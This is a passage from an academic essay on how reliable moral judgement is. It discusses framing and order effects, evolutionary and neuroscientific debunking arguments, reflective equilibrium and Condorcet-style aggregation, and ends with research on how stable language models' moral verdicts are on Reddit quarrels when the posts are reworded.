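If errors come from a general weakness in a person's judgement, they should cluster, with some people erring often and others hardly ever. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong repeated their dilemmas after a week, which allows a rough check for clustering among reversed verdicts. If every participant's verdicts had the same 14% chance of reversing, about 40% of participants would have reversed none of their six verdicts, 40% one and 4% more than two. The actual figures were 46%, 33% and 5%. People therefore seem to differ slightly in how often they reverse their verdicts, and one reversal is only a weak sign that someone's other verdicts would reverse too. This check cannot detect a consistent prejudice, which would produce errors without reversals.

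A debunking argument tries to show that certain beliefs are unjustified because of what causes people to hold them. In *Regard for Reason in the Moral Mind* (2018), Joshua May argues that a debunker has to identify an influence that is both substantial and defective. An influence is substantial if people would often reach a different verdict without it, and defective if, like wishful thinking, it would leave a belief based on it unjustified. He thinks any one influence is unlikely to meet both conditions across a large class of moral beliefs. In *How to Debunk Moral Beliefs* (2019), Kumar and May turn this into a dilemma for sweeping arguments that appeal to evolution, emotion or framing. Either the factor such an argument cites is not a main basis for the beliefs, or it does not make them unjustified. They think some empirical arguments can avoid the dilemma.

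May argues that framing fails the first condition because it changes only a minority of moral judgements, and those only slightly. McDonald, Yin and colleagues (2019) criticise his estimates in *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?* and argue that framing would be a problem even if the estimates were right. This is plausible for the kinds of case researchers have tested, since even a modest chance that the wording determined a verdict can matter when lives are at stake. But their argument doesn't show that the problem extends to other kinds of judgement, and whether it does depends on how framing works.

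In *Analyzing debunking arguments in moral psychology*, Demaree-Cotton questions whether a verdict must come from a defective process if changing an irrelevant factor would have changed it. May and his opponents all assume that it must, as she had in her survey. She imagines that an experimenter makes her angry before asking about a moral case. The anger makes the question seem important, so she thinks carefully about the victim and the injustice and concludes that the act was wrong. In a cheerful mood she would have daydreamed and called the act permissible. Her mood determined her verdict, but she reached it by a good process and is justified in believing it.

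The example shows that a change of verdict does not by itself show that both verdicts are faulty. Framing is still a problem, because one of two conflicting verdicts must be wrong, and nothing suggests that people usually think harder under one wording than another. The example matters mainly for untested judgements, because the cause of known errors affects where we should expect others. If a cheerful mood causes errors by making people daydream, we should expect them wherever people are not paying attention, whatever the subject, but if one emotive word causes them, we should expect them where that word occurs.

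Kauppinen offers such an explanation for order effects in trolley cases. Several moral reasons apply in each case, including reasons to save more people, not to harm anyone against his will and not to use one person as a means of saving others. When someone considers the footbridge case first, it draws her attention to the reasons against harming and using people. She then gives those reasons more weight in the lever case, and because her intuition about that case is weak, they may change it. Her intuition about the footbridge case is stronger, so it stays the same whichever case comes first.

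If Kauppinen is right, the cause of these errors also affects judgements about many things besides trolleys. A newspaper report about a family facing eviction can draw attention to one reason and away from another, just as an earlier dilemma can. But a shift in attention will rarely change the verdict if all the reasons support the same one. The woman should then extend her doubts to other cases where serious reasons conflict and her view is not firm, which might include assisted dying. She need not extend them to her belief that her friend was wrong to lie for money, if nothing could be said in his defence. Kauppinen regards his explanation as fairly good news, because people can correct for the effect by considering a case alongside several others that bring out different reasons.

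### Evolution as a shared cause

Some philosophers think that all moral judgements have a suspect cause. Sharon Street gives the best-known argument for this in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). She argues that natural selection has strongly influenced what people value. For example, nearly all people think that they have reason to do what will keep them alive, and that they owe more to their own children than to strangers. Ancestors with these attitudes would have tended to leave more descendants than those who were indifferent to survival or neglected their children.

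Street argues against realism, the view that some things are right or good independently of what anyone thinks or feels. She asks realists how natural selection relates to these truths. If they say there is no relation, it would be a remarkable coincidence if selection had led people to the truth. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides determine the boat's course. If they say instead that selection favoured ancestors who could recognise moral truths, they are making a scientific claim, and she thinks there is a better explanation. Caring for one's children led to more surviving children, which is enough to explain why the attitude spread, whether or not it is correct. Reflection cannot easily solve the problem, because people assess some values by relying on others, which selection has also influenced.

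Street concludes that we should give up realism rather than morality. If what is valuable depends on people's attitudes, it is no coincidence that their attitudes are often right about it. Only someone who accepts both her argument and realism has to worry that moral judgement is unreliable as a whole.

Street's argument, unlike the argument from framing, does not begin with an error. Her realist is like the colour-blind Dalton would have been if everyone else were colour-blind too and nobody had built an instrument to measure wavelengths. The realist may have reason to suspect a fault in her moral judgement, but she has no independent way to find out how many mistakes the fault has caused.

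David Enoch and other realists reply by assuming that survival is at least somewhat good. They argue that natural selection, by leading people to value what helped them survive, led them towards things that really are good, even though it did not detect goodness. Street objects that this reply relies on a moral belief of the kind in question. Her objection has force, since intelligent creatures that had evolved to kill their siblings could defend their own values in the same way. But it does not show that most of our moral beliefs are false. Estimating how many are false would require comparing them with the truth, which nobody can do without relying on moral beliefs. The argument may therefore leave realists without any independent assurance that moral judgement is reliable, but it does not provide an estimate of how often moral judgement is wrong.

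Natural selection also explains some moral beliefs better than others. Attitudes to slavery and assisted dying have changed within a few generations, much too quickly for genetic evolution to explain. Someone might still argue that people reached their new views using evolved values, but selection would then have influenced those views only indirectly.

### Arguments against only some intuitions

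Peter Singer and Joshua Greene use evidence about the causes of moral judgements more selectively. In 2001, Greene and colleagues scanned people's brains while they considered dilemmas, and found that those like the footbridge case produced more activity in areas associated with emotion than those like the lever case. In *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005), Singer proposed an evolutionary explanation. For most of human history, people could harm each other only at close range, for example by hitting or strangling, so they evolved a strong emotional reaction against this kind of violence but none against pulling levers. Singer thinks it cannot matter morally whether a way of killing was already possible a million years ago. He concludes that we should give no weight to the reaction against pushing the man, and that it therefore does not count against utilitarianism, the view that we should do whatever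 produces the greatest total well-being.

Greene similarly argued in *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul* (2008) that judgements which appeal to rights and duties come largely from emotional reactions, and that philosophers invent principles afterwards to justify them.

On this view, the woman should distrust her verdict about the footbridge and keep the one that favours pulling the lever. The framing experiments suggest nearly the opposite, since the order of the cases strongly affects verdicts about the lever and, in most studies, has little effect on verdicts about the footbridge. The two kinds of evidence do not strictly conflict, because a verdict can be steady and still have a bad source, as the landlord's does. But they show that someone who looks only for inconsistency may distrust the wrong judgements.

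Selim Berker replied in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009) that if an evolutionary origin discredits intuitions about rights, it also discredits the intuitions that utilitarians rely on, since those presumably evolved too. He thought the best version of the argument was that intuitions about rights respond to a morally irrelevant factor, whether the harm is "up close and personal". But we need a moral judgement to tell us that this is irrelevant, and Berker argued that once we have made it, the brain scans add nothing. He also doubted that people's intuitions follow this distinction. In a case by Frances Kamm, five people in the path of a trolley are sitting on a huge turntable. Someone can save them by pushing the turntable round, but it will hit and kill a bystander. The push is close and physical, yet many people find it permissible.

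Greene replied in 2014 that science can still reveal which features people respond to, and that people may then recognise that some of these features do not matter. This is a good defence of behavioural experiments. For example, an employer may agree that an applicant's name is irrelevant and still need an experiment to discover that names affect her decisions. But Berker's point holds against brain scans, because the employer could know which part of her brain is active without knowing what she is responding to or whether it matters.

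Guy Kahane's *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011) divides these arguments into a causal premise, that some process explains a belief, and an epistemic premise, that the process does not track the truth. Kahane worries that both premises may apply to far more beliefs than the debunker intends. If natural selection does not track moral truth, the argument discredits every moral belief that natural selection explains. These probably include the belief that pain is bad, which utilitarians need and which is very easy to explain in evolutionary terms. An argument aimed at a few intuitions about rights may therefore count against all moral beliefs.

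Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer replied in 2012 that evolution does not explain why anyone would accept that one person's good matters no more than another's. Selection would favour people who cared most about their relatives and allies, so this belief must come from some other capacity, which they take to be reason. Even if they are right, the belief does not specify what anyone's good consists of. To turn it into practical advice, they need further beliefs about pain, pleasure and well-being. An evolutionary explanation for those beliefs is easy to find, so the reply protects the principle of equal concern but not, by itself, a complete ethical theory.

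Rini describes a regress in *Debunking Debunking* (2016). Suppose someone debunks an intuition by showing that physical contact influenced it. They have to judge that physical contact is morally irrelevant. Some psychological process produced this moral judgement too, so we can ask whether that process is a good one. To answer, they must make another moral judgement, which raises the same question. The series has no end, so wherever they stop, they rely on a judgement whose origins they have not examined.

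We can use a judgement without first showing that it has a reliable origin. Otherwise every check would need a further check, and we couldn't even use sight to check sight. Asking where a judgement came from doesn't by itself give us a reason to distrust it. For example, a teacher might learn that she gives lower marks to essays in untidy handwriting. She judges that handwriting has nothing to do with the quality of an argument. Handwriting didn't influence that judgement, and she has no particular reason to suspect any other fault in it, so she can use it to correct her marks without first establishing that all her judgements are sound.

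A selective argument can be contained in this way if the cause it cites affects the judgements it attacks but not the ones it relies on. The word "kill" may sway the woman when she reads about the lever but not when she considers whether wording matters. An argument from evolution is much harder to contain, because evolution plausibly contributed to both sets of judgements. A broader cause threatens more judgements, which leaves fewer for deciding whether that cause is a fault.

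### One faculty or several

Jennifer Nado argues in *Why Intuition?* (2014) that the states philosophers call intuitions come from several psychological mechanisms rather than one, and that these may differ greatly in reliability. It is therefore a mistake to infer from errors in one group of intuitions that intuition in general is unreliable. Her argument counts equally against defenders of intuition who infer from some reliable intuitions that the others are reliable too.

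Nado was writing about philosophical intuitions of all kinds, including those about knowledge and language, but there is some evidence that moral judgement itself depends on separable processes. In 2007, Michael Koenigs, Liane Young and colleagues studied six people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that is involved in emotion. In emotionally difficult dilemmas, the patients were unusually willing to approve of directly harming one person to save several, but they judged other moral dilemmas much as people without the damage did. The sample was very small, and the result does not show which group judged correctly. But it shows that a change in one process can greatly alter some moral judgements and leave others largely unchanged.

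Such processes need not correspond to the subjects into which people divide ethics. In 2010 Young and colleagues used magnetic pulses to disrupt activity in a region near the back of the brain that people use when thinking about others' beliefs and intentions. Participants then gave less weight to intentions and judged failed attempts to harm someone less severely. A lasting fault of this kind could distort judgements about lies, accidents and failed murders, which seem to have little in common, but might not affect a judgement about how to divide an inheritance. In language models, too, narrow training can change answers on apparently unrelated subjects.

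So which other judgements the woman should distrust depends on what caused her error, not just on how closely they resemble the trolley case. If a particular word swayed her, she should look for that word in other questions, whatever they are about. If she tends to overlook a reason when another is more vivid, she should check her views wherever reasons conflict. If she can't tell what happened, she should fall back on error rates for the narrowest class of cases that researchers have fairly sampled. For the lever case, that class is a few well-studied dilemmas. Nobody has yet measured such a rate for judgements about a friend's lie.

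## How much error is too much, and what correction can do

Sinnott-Armstrong names no exact cut-off for reliability, but he thinks, for example, that a woman's belief is clearly not justified if she can reasonably put the chance that it is false as high as 45%. Demaree-Cotton replies that the framing studies suggest about 80% of verdicts would have stayed the same under another frame. She thinks 80% reliability is enough for at least initial justification, which later evidence can still remove. She admits that her intuitions about this are not very strong, and she is less certain about reliability of 70 to 80%.

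Neither of them derives a cut-off from anything more basic. Andow (2016), in *Reliable but not home free?*, points out that the 80% measures consistency, not reliability. He also finds a 20% chance of a different answer surprisingly high for one irrelevant influence, since he expects several others.

The studies set an upper limit on reliability. On the assumptions used for the car-sale results, a gap of 20 percentage points between two frames means at least 10% of answers are wrong on average, so reliability is at most 90%. But framing alone is unlikely to produce an error rate of 45%, because it would have to sway 90% of people. Andow notes that framing effects alone could never show that yes-or-no verdicts are right less than half the time.

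Disagreement can bring a verdict closer to Sinnott-Armstrong's 45% than framing does. A woman's verdict about the footbridge may stay the same however the case is framed. But if all she knows is that people like her divide almost evenly, as they did in Lanteri and colleagues' experiment, she should think her verdict nearly as likely to be wrong as right. To claim better odds, she needs a reason to think she judges such cases better than the others do.

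### What is at stake

McDonald and colleagues argue that how much unreliability is too much depends on the consequences of an error. An error rate that is acceptable where mistakes do little harm may be unacceptable where they can break up a family. They conclude that science alone cannot settle whether moral judgement is reliable enough, although nobody can settle it without measuring how often framing changes verdicts.

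How sure someone should be before acting on a moral judgement depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. Suppose a daughter has to decide whether to ask doctors to stop treating her father, who can no longer speak for himself, and she thinks stopping would be right. If stopping wrongly would be nine times as bad as continuing wrongly, she should ask them to stop only if the chance that she is right is above 90%. At 90%, a 10% risk of the worse mistake balances a 90% risk of the lesser one. In general, if acting wrongly is k times as bad as wrongly holding back, the chance of being right has to exceed k/(k + 1). When the two mistakes are equally bad, anything over half is enough. If she can get good advice quickly, she should probably ask for it even when she is 95% sure.

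It is less clear that the stakes affect what she may believe. She would have the same evidence if she were discussing a stranger's father in an evening class, and it seems odd that her belief that stopping is right could be justified there but not at the bedside. On one view, the evidence determines how confident she should be, and the stakes determine only how confident she must be before she acts. Other philosophers accept pragmatic encroachment, the view that practical stakes can affect knowledge or justified belief even if the evidence stays the same. An anonymous reviewer suggested a related idea to Demaree-Cotton, that moral beliefs may have to be more reliable than everyday perceptual beliefs to be justified, because they are so important.

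The daughter gets much the same advice on either view, but one view is worse for intuitionism than the other. McDonald and colleagues describe critics who conclude that moral intuitions are not justified in themselves. High stakes support that conclusion only if they affect whether a belief is justified. Otherwise the daughter may be justified in believing her intuition without confirmation, though it would be reckless to act on it. Even if stakes do affect belief, the argument from high stakes does not apply to the many moral judgements that have no practical consequences for the person who makes them, such as a reader's verdict on a character in a novel.

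Demaree-Cotton also considers the direction of the errors. We might tolerate more framing effects if they only led people to condemn permissible acts, and never to approve of impermissible ones. Order effects in trolley cases partly fit this pattern, since people who have just considered the footbridge case are less willing to turn the trolley. But errors of this kind can still do harm, because if turning the trolley is right, someone who refuses lets five people die instead of one.

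### Changes of strength

Framing can change how firmly people hold a judgement without reversing it, and a count of reversed verdicts would leave out that effect. Andow imagines a survey with a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree), in which the average answer is 1.2 under one framing and 2.5 under another. The participants tend to disagree under both framings, but much less firmly under the second.

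The strength of an intuition matters because people weigh moral considerations against each other. In another of Andow's examples, John and Jane both think it wrong to claim benefits without being legally entitled to them, and both think the state should support people with certain disabilities. John feels strongly about the first and only weakly about the second, while Jane feels the reverse. They would probably design different benefits systems even though they agree on both points. A brief influence on an intuition's strength could also have lasting effects. A student who always studies climate change straight after reproductive ethics might feel the claims of future generations less strongly. She might then dismiss an argument she would otherwise have taken seriously, and choose a different research subject.

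Andow's evidence that framing changes the strength of moral judgements is suggestive at best. One study he uses asked how much control a person had over the outcome, which is not a moral question. Another, by Wiegmann and colleagues, found large order effects on ratings, but the share of participants on each side also changed. When the act was opening a trapdoor, the average ratings in the two orders were 3.24 and 2.12, both below the midpoint of a six-point scale. Yet 52% opposed the act in one order and 80% in the other, so much of the difference may come from people who would have changed sides if they had seen the other order. Repeated ratings show changes in strength more clearly, though they do not involve framing. In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study, 49% of ratings changed after a week, and in about half of those changes the participant stayed on the same side but held the view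 more or less firmly.

Andow suggests that philosophers could ignore the strength of their intuitions and rely only on which answer each favours. When intuitions conflict, they could survey other people or look for an explanation that discredits one of them. He doubts that philosophers could do this consistently, because people often weigh intuitions without noticing. His remedy would also discard useful information, since people tend to feel more confident about cases where verdicts are stable. Andow points out that this link between confidence and stability would appear even if framing shifted strong and weak intuitions equally, because a small shift is enough to reverse a weak one. If so, a strong intuition is a good sign that the wording has not reversed the verdict, but the wording may still have made the intuition stronger or weaker than it should be.

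### A need for confirmation

If moral intuitions of a certain kind are too unreliable, people should not rely on them without confirmation. This is a weaker conclusion than scepticism, which denies that anyone's moral beliefs of that kind are justified. McDonald and colleagues say that moral judgements can still be justified, though they think justification requires inference, not just intuition.

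Whether requiring confirmation leads to scepticism depends on how many judgements require it. If every moral intuition does, the woman who judged the lever has no moral judgement to start from. She could avoid scepticism only by deriving a moral conclusion from entirely non-moral premises, which many philosophers think is impossible. According to study questions on Sinnott-Armstrong's work from Oxford University Press, his critics accuse him of leading people into scepticism, and he admits that a belief may need confirmation without needing inference, but denies that this weakens his attack on intuitionism.

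Sometimes a person can restore her trust in a judgement without confirming it. The traveller with last year's timetable could get new evidence about the 9.15 by asking a guard. But if she learns instead that the company has not changed its timetable, she has only removed her reason for doubt. Demaree-Cotton replies to Sinnott-Armstrong that evidence of weak framing effects likewise only removes a reason to doubt a moral intuition, so the intuition's justification remains non-inferential.

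Her reply protects intuitionism as a theory of where justification comes from, but it is less useful in practice. The woman can dismiss the doubt only if she knows how reliable she is on the question, and nobody has measured this for most moral questions. She will usually find it easier to look for confirmation.

### When five judgements are better than one

Judgements that confirm one another can be more reliable together than any of them is alone. Suppose five people consider whether the daughter should ask the doctors to stop. Each has an 80% chance of being right, and their errors are independent, meaning that one person's error does not make another's more likely. The chance that all five are right is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The chance that exactly four are right is 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2, or 41%, and for exactly three it is 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2², or 20%. Adding these gives a 94% chance that the majority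 is right.

The Marquis de Condorcet proved a general version of this result in 1785. The result depends on how reliable the individual judgements are and whether their errors are independent, as the table shows.

| Chance that each judgement is right | Majority of five, if errors are independent | Majority of five, if all share the same errors |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 94% | 80% |
| 55% | 59% | 55% |
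| 45% | 41% | 45% |

The middle row corresponds to Sinnott-Armstrong's example of a belief with a 45% chance of error. A majority of five such judgements is only slightly more reliable than a single judgement, but a majority of 101 independent judgements would be right about 84% of the time. Judgements that he would call unjustified individually could therefore support a conclusion well together. If each judgement is more likely to be wrong than right, consulting more people makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

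Errors that have a shared cause limit how accurate a majority can be. Suppose that each person is right 80% of the time overall, but that a common prejudice misleads all of them in one case out of ten. If their other errors are independent, a majority of five is right about 89% of the time, and adding more people cannot raise this above 90%.

The daughter should therefore consider how her advisers formed their opinions. Agreement among five relatives who all heard the choice described as "giving up on Dad" is weaker evidence than agreement among five who heard it described in different ways. She would gain even less by asking one relative five times. If framing always sways the same fifth of people, it won't help to ask one of them again, but it will help to ask different people.

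A person can approach a moral question in several ways, such as judging the case itself, comparing it with a clearer case and considering what a plausible principle implies. If she makes an error in one of these, her conclusion can still be right, provided the others are sound and do not share the error's cause. But a conclusion that requires several judgements all to be right may be less reliable than each of them. If a policy depends on five independent verdicts, each 80% likely to be right, the chance that all five are right is only about 33%.

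### Reflective equilibrium

A person cannot learn how to revise conflicting verdicts by counting them. Many moral philosophers recommend reflective equilibrium, in which she adjusts her verdicts and principles to each other until they agree. Nelson Goodman proposed the idea to justify rules of inference, and John Rawls named it and brought it into ethics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes the verdicts as views the person actually holds and the principles as candidate descriptions of her moral outlook. Beisbart and Brun (2024), in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, add that in the "wide" version, her background theories must also support the result. These might include findings about when moral judgement goes wrong.

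*If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right* (Barak-Corren, Tsay and colleagues, 2017) describes two cases in which an empty boxcar is rolling towards a group of workmen. In the first, someone can flip a switch to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one man. In the second, someone can flip a switch that opens a trapdoor and drops a large man in front of the boxcar, killing him but slowing the boxcar enough for the others to escape. Neither act involves pushing anyone, so physical contact cannot explain why people judge them differently.

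Suppose a woman judges that diverting the boxcar is permissible and that dropping the man is wrong. She is also sure that a surgeon must not kill a patient to give his organs to five others. She then looks for a principle that accounts for all three judgements.

| | Diverting the boxcar | Dropping the man | Killing the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Her verdicts** | Permissible | Wrong | Wrong |
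| Save as many lives as possible | Permissible | Permissible | Permissible |
| Never actively harm anyone | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Never harm anyone as a means of saving others | Permissible | Wrong | Wrong |

If she accepts the principle of saving as many lives as possible, she has to give up two verdicts, including her firmest, the one about the surgeon. If she accepts a ban on all active harm, she has to give up only the verdict about diverting the boxcar. The last principle, a strict form of the doctrine of double effect, fits all three verdicts. The man on the side track plays no part in saving the others, who would be just as safe if he were not there. But the plan to open the trapdoor works only if the boxcar hits the man. She provisionally accepts the doctrine.

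Next she tries her new principle on a case in which the side track loops back to the main one. Without the man on the loop to stop it, the trolley would come round and kill the five anyway. She thinks turning the trolley is permissible, but her principle forbids it because the plan relies on the man's body. She has to revise either the verdict or the principle.

Her background theories can help her choose. In an experiment by Liao and colleagues, cited in Demaree-Cotton's survey, 56% of participants who considered the footbridge first denied that turning the trolley onto the loop was permissible, compared with 34% of those who considered the ordinary side track first. The woman also considered the ordinary side track before the loop, so she gives her verdict on the loop little weight and keeps the principle. But the order of cases can also influence which principles people accept, so she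 should start again from the trapdoor and see whether she reaches the same result. If she does, her verdicts, her principle and what she knows about framing agree, though another case could upset that agreement. Someone who felt surer about the loop might reasonably have given up the principle instead.

### Unreliable inputs

An obvious worry is that the process cannot produce good results from bad starting points. Ellis and McBrayer (2019), in *A Phenomenal Defense of Reflective Equilibrium*, call this the "Garbage-In, Garbage-Out" objection. According to the objection, someone who uses the method also has no principled reason to rely on some initial judgements rather than others. The landlord who refuses tenants from a certain ethnic group could reach a stable equilibrium by adopting the principle that people owe fair treatment only to members of their own group, which fits his verdicts.

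R. M. Hare and Peter Singer raised similar objections in the 1970s, arguing that prejudice and religious upbringing shape many moral convictions. *Fresh Air?* discusses Singer's later use of Joshua Greene's research for the same purpose. Singer thinks Greene's findings undermine the practice of using intuitions as data to test moral principles, and so cast doubt on reflective equilibrium.

Rawls tried to keep bad judgements out by admitting only "considered" ones, which a person makes confidently, without hesitation, and when she is not upset. This would exclude some careless verdicts, but it would admit the landlord's, because the landlord is calm and confident. Beisbart and Brun also report the complaint that such filters assume answers to moral questions. Someone who has just witnessed an injustice may be upset because she sees clearly how bad it was.

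Rettig (2017), in *Reflective Equilibrium*, argues that the method does not involve moral intuitions at all, because intuitions are non-inferential beliefs. Beisbart and Brun agree that the starting points need not be intuitions. A person may begin with a conclusion drawn from an earlier theory, and may leave out an intuition she has already rejected. But they allow that ethics may need intuitions, and note that Singer himself relies on "rational intuitions" for basic principles. Changing the name or source of the starting points does not remove the worry, because a belief the landlord inferred from a racist theory is no better than one he absorbed as a child.

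Beisbart and Brun's own solution is to use background theories about intuition, memory and other sources to help decide which judgements to reject, as the woman did with the loop. They also point out that every starting point is open to revision, so the process may remove a bad one even if no filter caught it. This works well when errors are scattered, because they will then tend to conflict with the person's sounder judgements. It fails when the errors have a shared cause, as with the five advisers. If the landlord once feels sorry for a family he has turned away, this reaction conflicts with nearly everything else he believes about them, and he may dismiss it as sentimental. To correct his errors, he would need to take seriously something from outside his own outlook, such as the objections of the people he turns away.

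Background theories are of little help where few studies exist. The woman could discount her verdict about the loop only because somebody had run an experiment on it. The process also depends on how firmly she holds each judgement, since she usually gives up the weaker one when two conflict. Andow suspects that framing can change how firmly someone holds a verdict without reversing it. If so, framing can influence her final views even when her first answers would have been the same under any wording.

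### Judging two cases together

Barak-Corren and colleagues tested what people do when they face conflicting cases at once. They divided 300 people recruited online into three groups. One group read only about diverting the boxcar, which would save three workmen, and 75.5% said they would do it. Another read only about opening the trapdoor, which would drop a man but save five people, and 41% said they would do it. The last group imagined standing between two railway lines with both emergencies happening and time to flip only one switch. In that group, 45% chose to open the trapdoor and save five, 18% chose to divert the boxcar and save three, and 37% chose to do nothing.

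The experimenters matched each option to one principle. Dropping the man saves the most lives, doing nothing avoids active harm, and only the doctrine of double effect favours diverting the boxcar. They concluded that people who consider the cases together abandon double effect for one of the other two principles, which are easier to put into words.

The fall from 75.5% to 18% exaggerates how many people changed their minds. Someone who would flip either switch if it were the only one has good reason, when she can flip only one of the two, to choose the one that saves five. If everyone willing to drop the man would also divert the boxcar, then from the separate answers we should expect 41% to drop the man, 34.5% to divert the boxcar and 24.5% to do nothing, without anyone revising a judgement. Support for diverting was about 16 points lower than this, and support for doing nothing was higher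 by most of that amount. Some of the additional people who chose to do nothing may have found the choice too difficult, as the experimenters themselves acknowledge. The evidence that comparison weakens double effect is therefore real but modest.

Comparing the two cases also seems to have pushed people towards opposite principles. Both principles treat the cases alike, but following one means killing a man and following the other means letting five die. If the question has one right answer, at least one group became consistent by adopting a mistaken principle.

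Looking at two options together can also change what people attend to. Barak-Corren and colleagues describe research in which people who considered one job offer at a time preferred a salary of $75,000, when similar colleagues earned the same, over a salary of $85,000, when those colleagues earned $95,000. When they saw both offers, they tended to prefer the higher salary. The comparison made the extra $10,000 easier to notice, but that does not show they were wrong to care about equal pay. Participants in *Moral preference reversals* likewise changed which of two killings they judged worse when they considered them together. When cases really differ, seeing them side by side is another way of framing them, so a person should not assume that her verdict on the pair is correct.

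This problem is smaller when the two cases are morally equivalent, because then any difference between the verdicts is a mistake. In *Fallible but improvable*, a study presented in 2026, participants judged such cases one at a time, then judged them again in one of three ways. The researchers added up the differences between each participant's paired answers to get an inconsistency score. On average, the score fell by 23% among people who again saw the cases one at a time, and by 38% among those who saw each pair on one screen. It fell by 48% among those who also saw their earlier answers and had to say whether these were consistent, but this was not a statistically significant improvement over seeing each pair on one screen.

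Random variation cannot easily explain these improvements, since it should make about as many pairs more inconsistent as less inconsistent, and only 7% of the inconsistent pairs became more inconsistent. But people who see two similar cases on one screen may give the same answer twice to look consistent, and nobody checked whether the revised answers were closer to the truth. Some people recognised an inconsistency but did not remove it, and some removed one without admitting that it was there. Even among those who saw the pairs together, about a quarter of the inconsistent pairs did not change.

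## How stable language models' moral verdicts are

A language model normally keeps no record of a question once the researcher starts a new conversation. The same model can therefore judge both versions of a case without its first answer influencing its second, whereas a person might remember their first answer and be influenced by it.

A language model's verdict can change by chance, even when the question stays the same. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word, or part of a word, and usually picks among the likely ones at random. Suppose it condemns a certain lie in 90% of runs. Two runs with the same wording will then disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), and a researcher who asked once under each of two wordings could mistake such a disagreement for an effect of the wording. She has to repeat the original question several times to measure how often the verdict changes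 by chance, then check whether a different presentation changes it more often.

### Quarrels from Reddit

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran a test of this kind on 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum called "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a quarrel and ask who was in the wrong. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, all released between September 2024 and April 2025, judged each post three times. A model could blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or say that it needed more information, and its most frequent verdict counted as its usual one. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then rewrote every post in 11 ways, and the four models judged each new version once, giving 129,156 judgements. Two reviewers read 100 of the rewritten posts and agreed that all of them kept the central conflict.

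Three of the rewrites changed only the surface, by removing a sentence, altering a trivial detail or adding an irrelevant one, such as a remark about the weather. Two retold the story without the forum's slang, one in the first person and one in the third. The other six added a short remark that might sway the reader, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted." The table shows how often each kind of rewrite changed the verdict. The last column gives the share of original posts that did not get the same verdict in all three identical runs.

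| Model | Surface edit | Retelling | Persuasive remark | Three identical runs disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% | 9.8% |
| All four | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% | 8.3% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that surface edits caused few reversals beyond those that chance would produce. But the last column is too high an estimate of chance reversals, because it counts every post on which any of three runs differed, while each rewritten post was run only once and compared with the usual verdict. If a model's runs vary between two verdicts, chance should produce between a third and two thirds as many reversals as the last column shows, or roughly 3% to 6% for the four models together. Surface edits therefore seem to have had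 a small effect of their own, except perhaps on DeepSeek V3. Some of that effect may be justified, since an edit can remove a relevant detail. In a post about body image, for example, Gemini removed a sentence that gave the narrator's height and weight.

A reversal in this study means any change between the five verdicts, including a change from blaming the narrator to blaming everyone. Across all the rewrites, 58% of reversals changed the verdict on whether the narrator was to blame at all, but the share was 28% for GPT-4.1 and 78% for Qwen2.5. The two models had nearly the same overall reversal rates (about 12% and 13%). By a rough calculation, though, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict on whether the narrator was to blame in about 3% of the rewritten posts, compared with about 10% for Qwen2.5.

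Verdicts changed most often in ambiguous cases. When a model blamed only the other party, its verdict changed in 8.9% of the rewritten posts. Verdicts that blamed no one changed far more often, though the paper gives two different rates for them, 30.2% and 54.0%. A model was also more likely to change its verdict on a rewritten post if its verdicts on the original had varied across repeated runs. In the main analysis, this correlation ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek V3, but the abstract gives higher figures.

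A user can check a verdict by asking a model the same question in several new conversations and distrusting the verdict if it varies. This check will miss many unstable verdicts, though. In 37.9% of the dilemmas, verdicts stayed the same after the surface edits but changed when the story was told in a different voice.

### Who tells the story

It may be reasonable to judge a story differently depending on who tells it. A narrator describing her own quarrel has an interest in looking good, and a careful judge allows for that. The same events told in the third person read like a neutral report, so the judge has less reason to suspect that something is missing. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that a retelling can also change how deliberate an act seems or how close the people are to each other.

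I doubt that viewpoint explains most of these reversals, because the first-person retelling kept the narrator's viewpoint and still changed 21.3% of verdicts. The third-person retelling changed 27.3%, only six points more. Both retellings dropped the forum's language. In the first-person version, "Am I the asshole?" became "Am I at fault?", which is a different question. A man who forgets his sister's birthday is at fault, but few people would call him an asshole for it. Some of the models' conflicting verdicts may therefore both be right.

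The same doubt applies to the persuasive remarks. If most of the narrator's friends think he overreacted, that is some evidence that he did, so a model can reasonably give it some weight. Adding this remark increased the share of verdicts blaming him by 4.3 percentage points.

In one post, a man asks whether he was wrong to question his girlfriend's wish for a cup of Earl Grey, given that caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the four models originally blamed no one. When the post ended with "I don't think I did anything wrong here" instead of a question, a change intended to help him, three of the four blamed him. His confidence might be a sign of how he generally treats her, but he expressed it after the conversation about the tea, so it could not have made his conduct any worse.

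### Instructions and answer options

Models also change their verdicts when only the instructions differ. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested this on 100 of the original posts. When a model had to explain itself before giving a verdict instead of afterwards, 22.8% of verdicts changed. Moving the instructions from the user's message to the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, changed 22.5%. GPT-4.1 had been the steadiest model in repeated runs, but this move changed 39% of its verdicts, compared with 11% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

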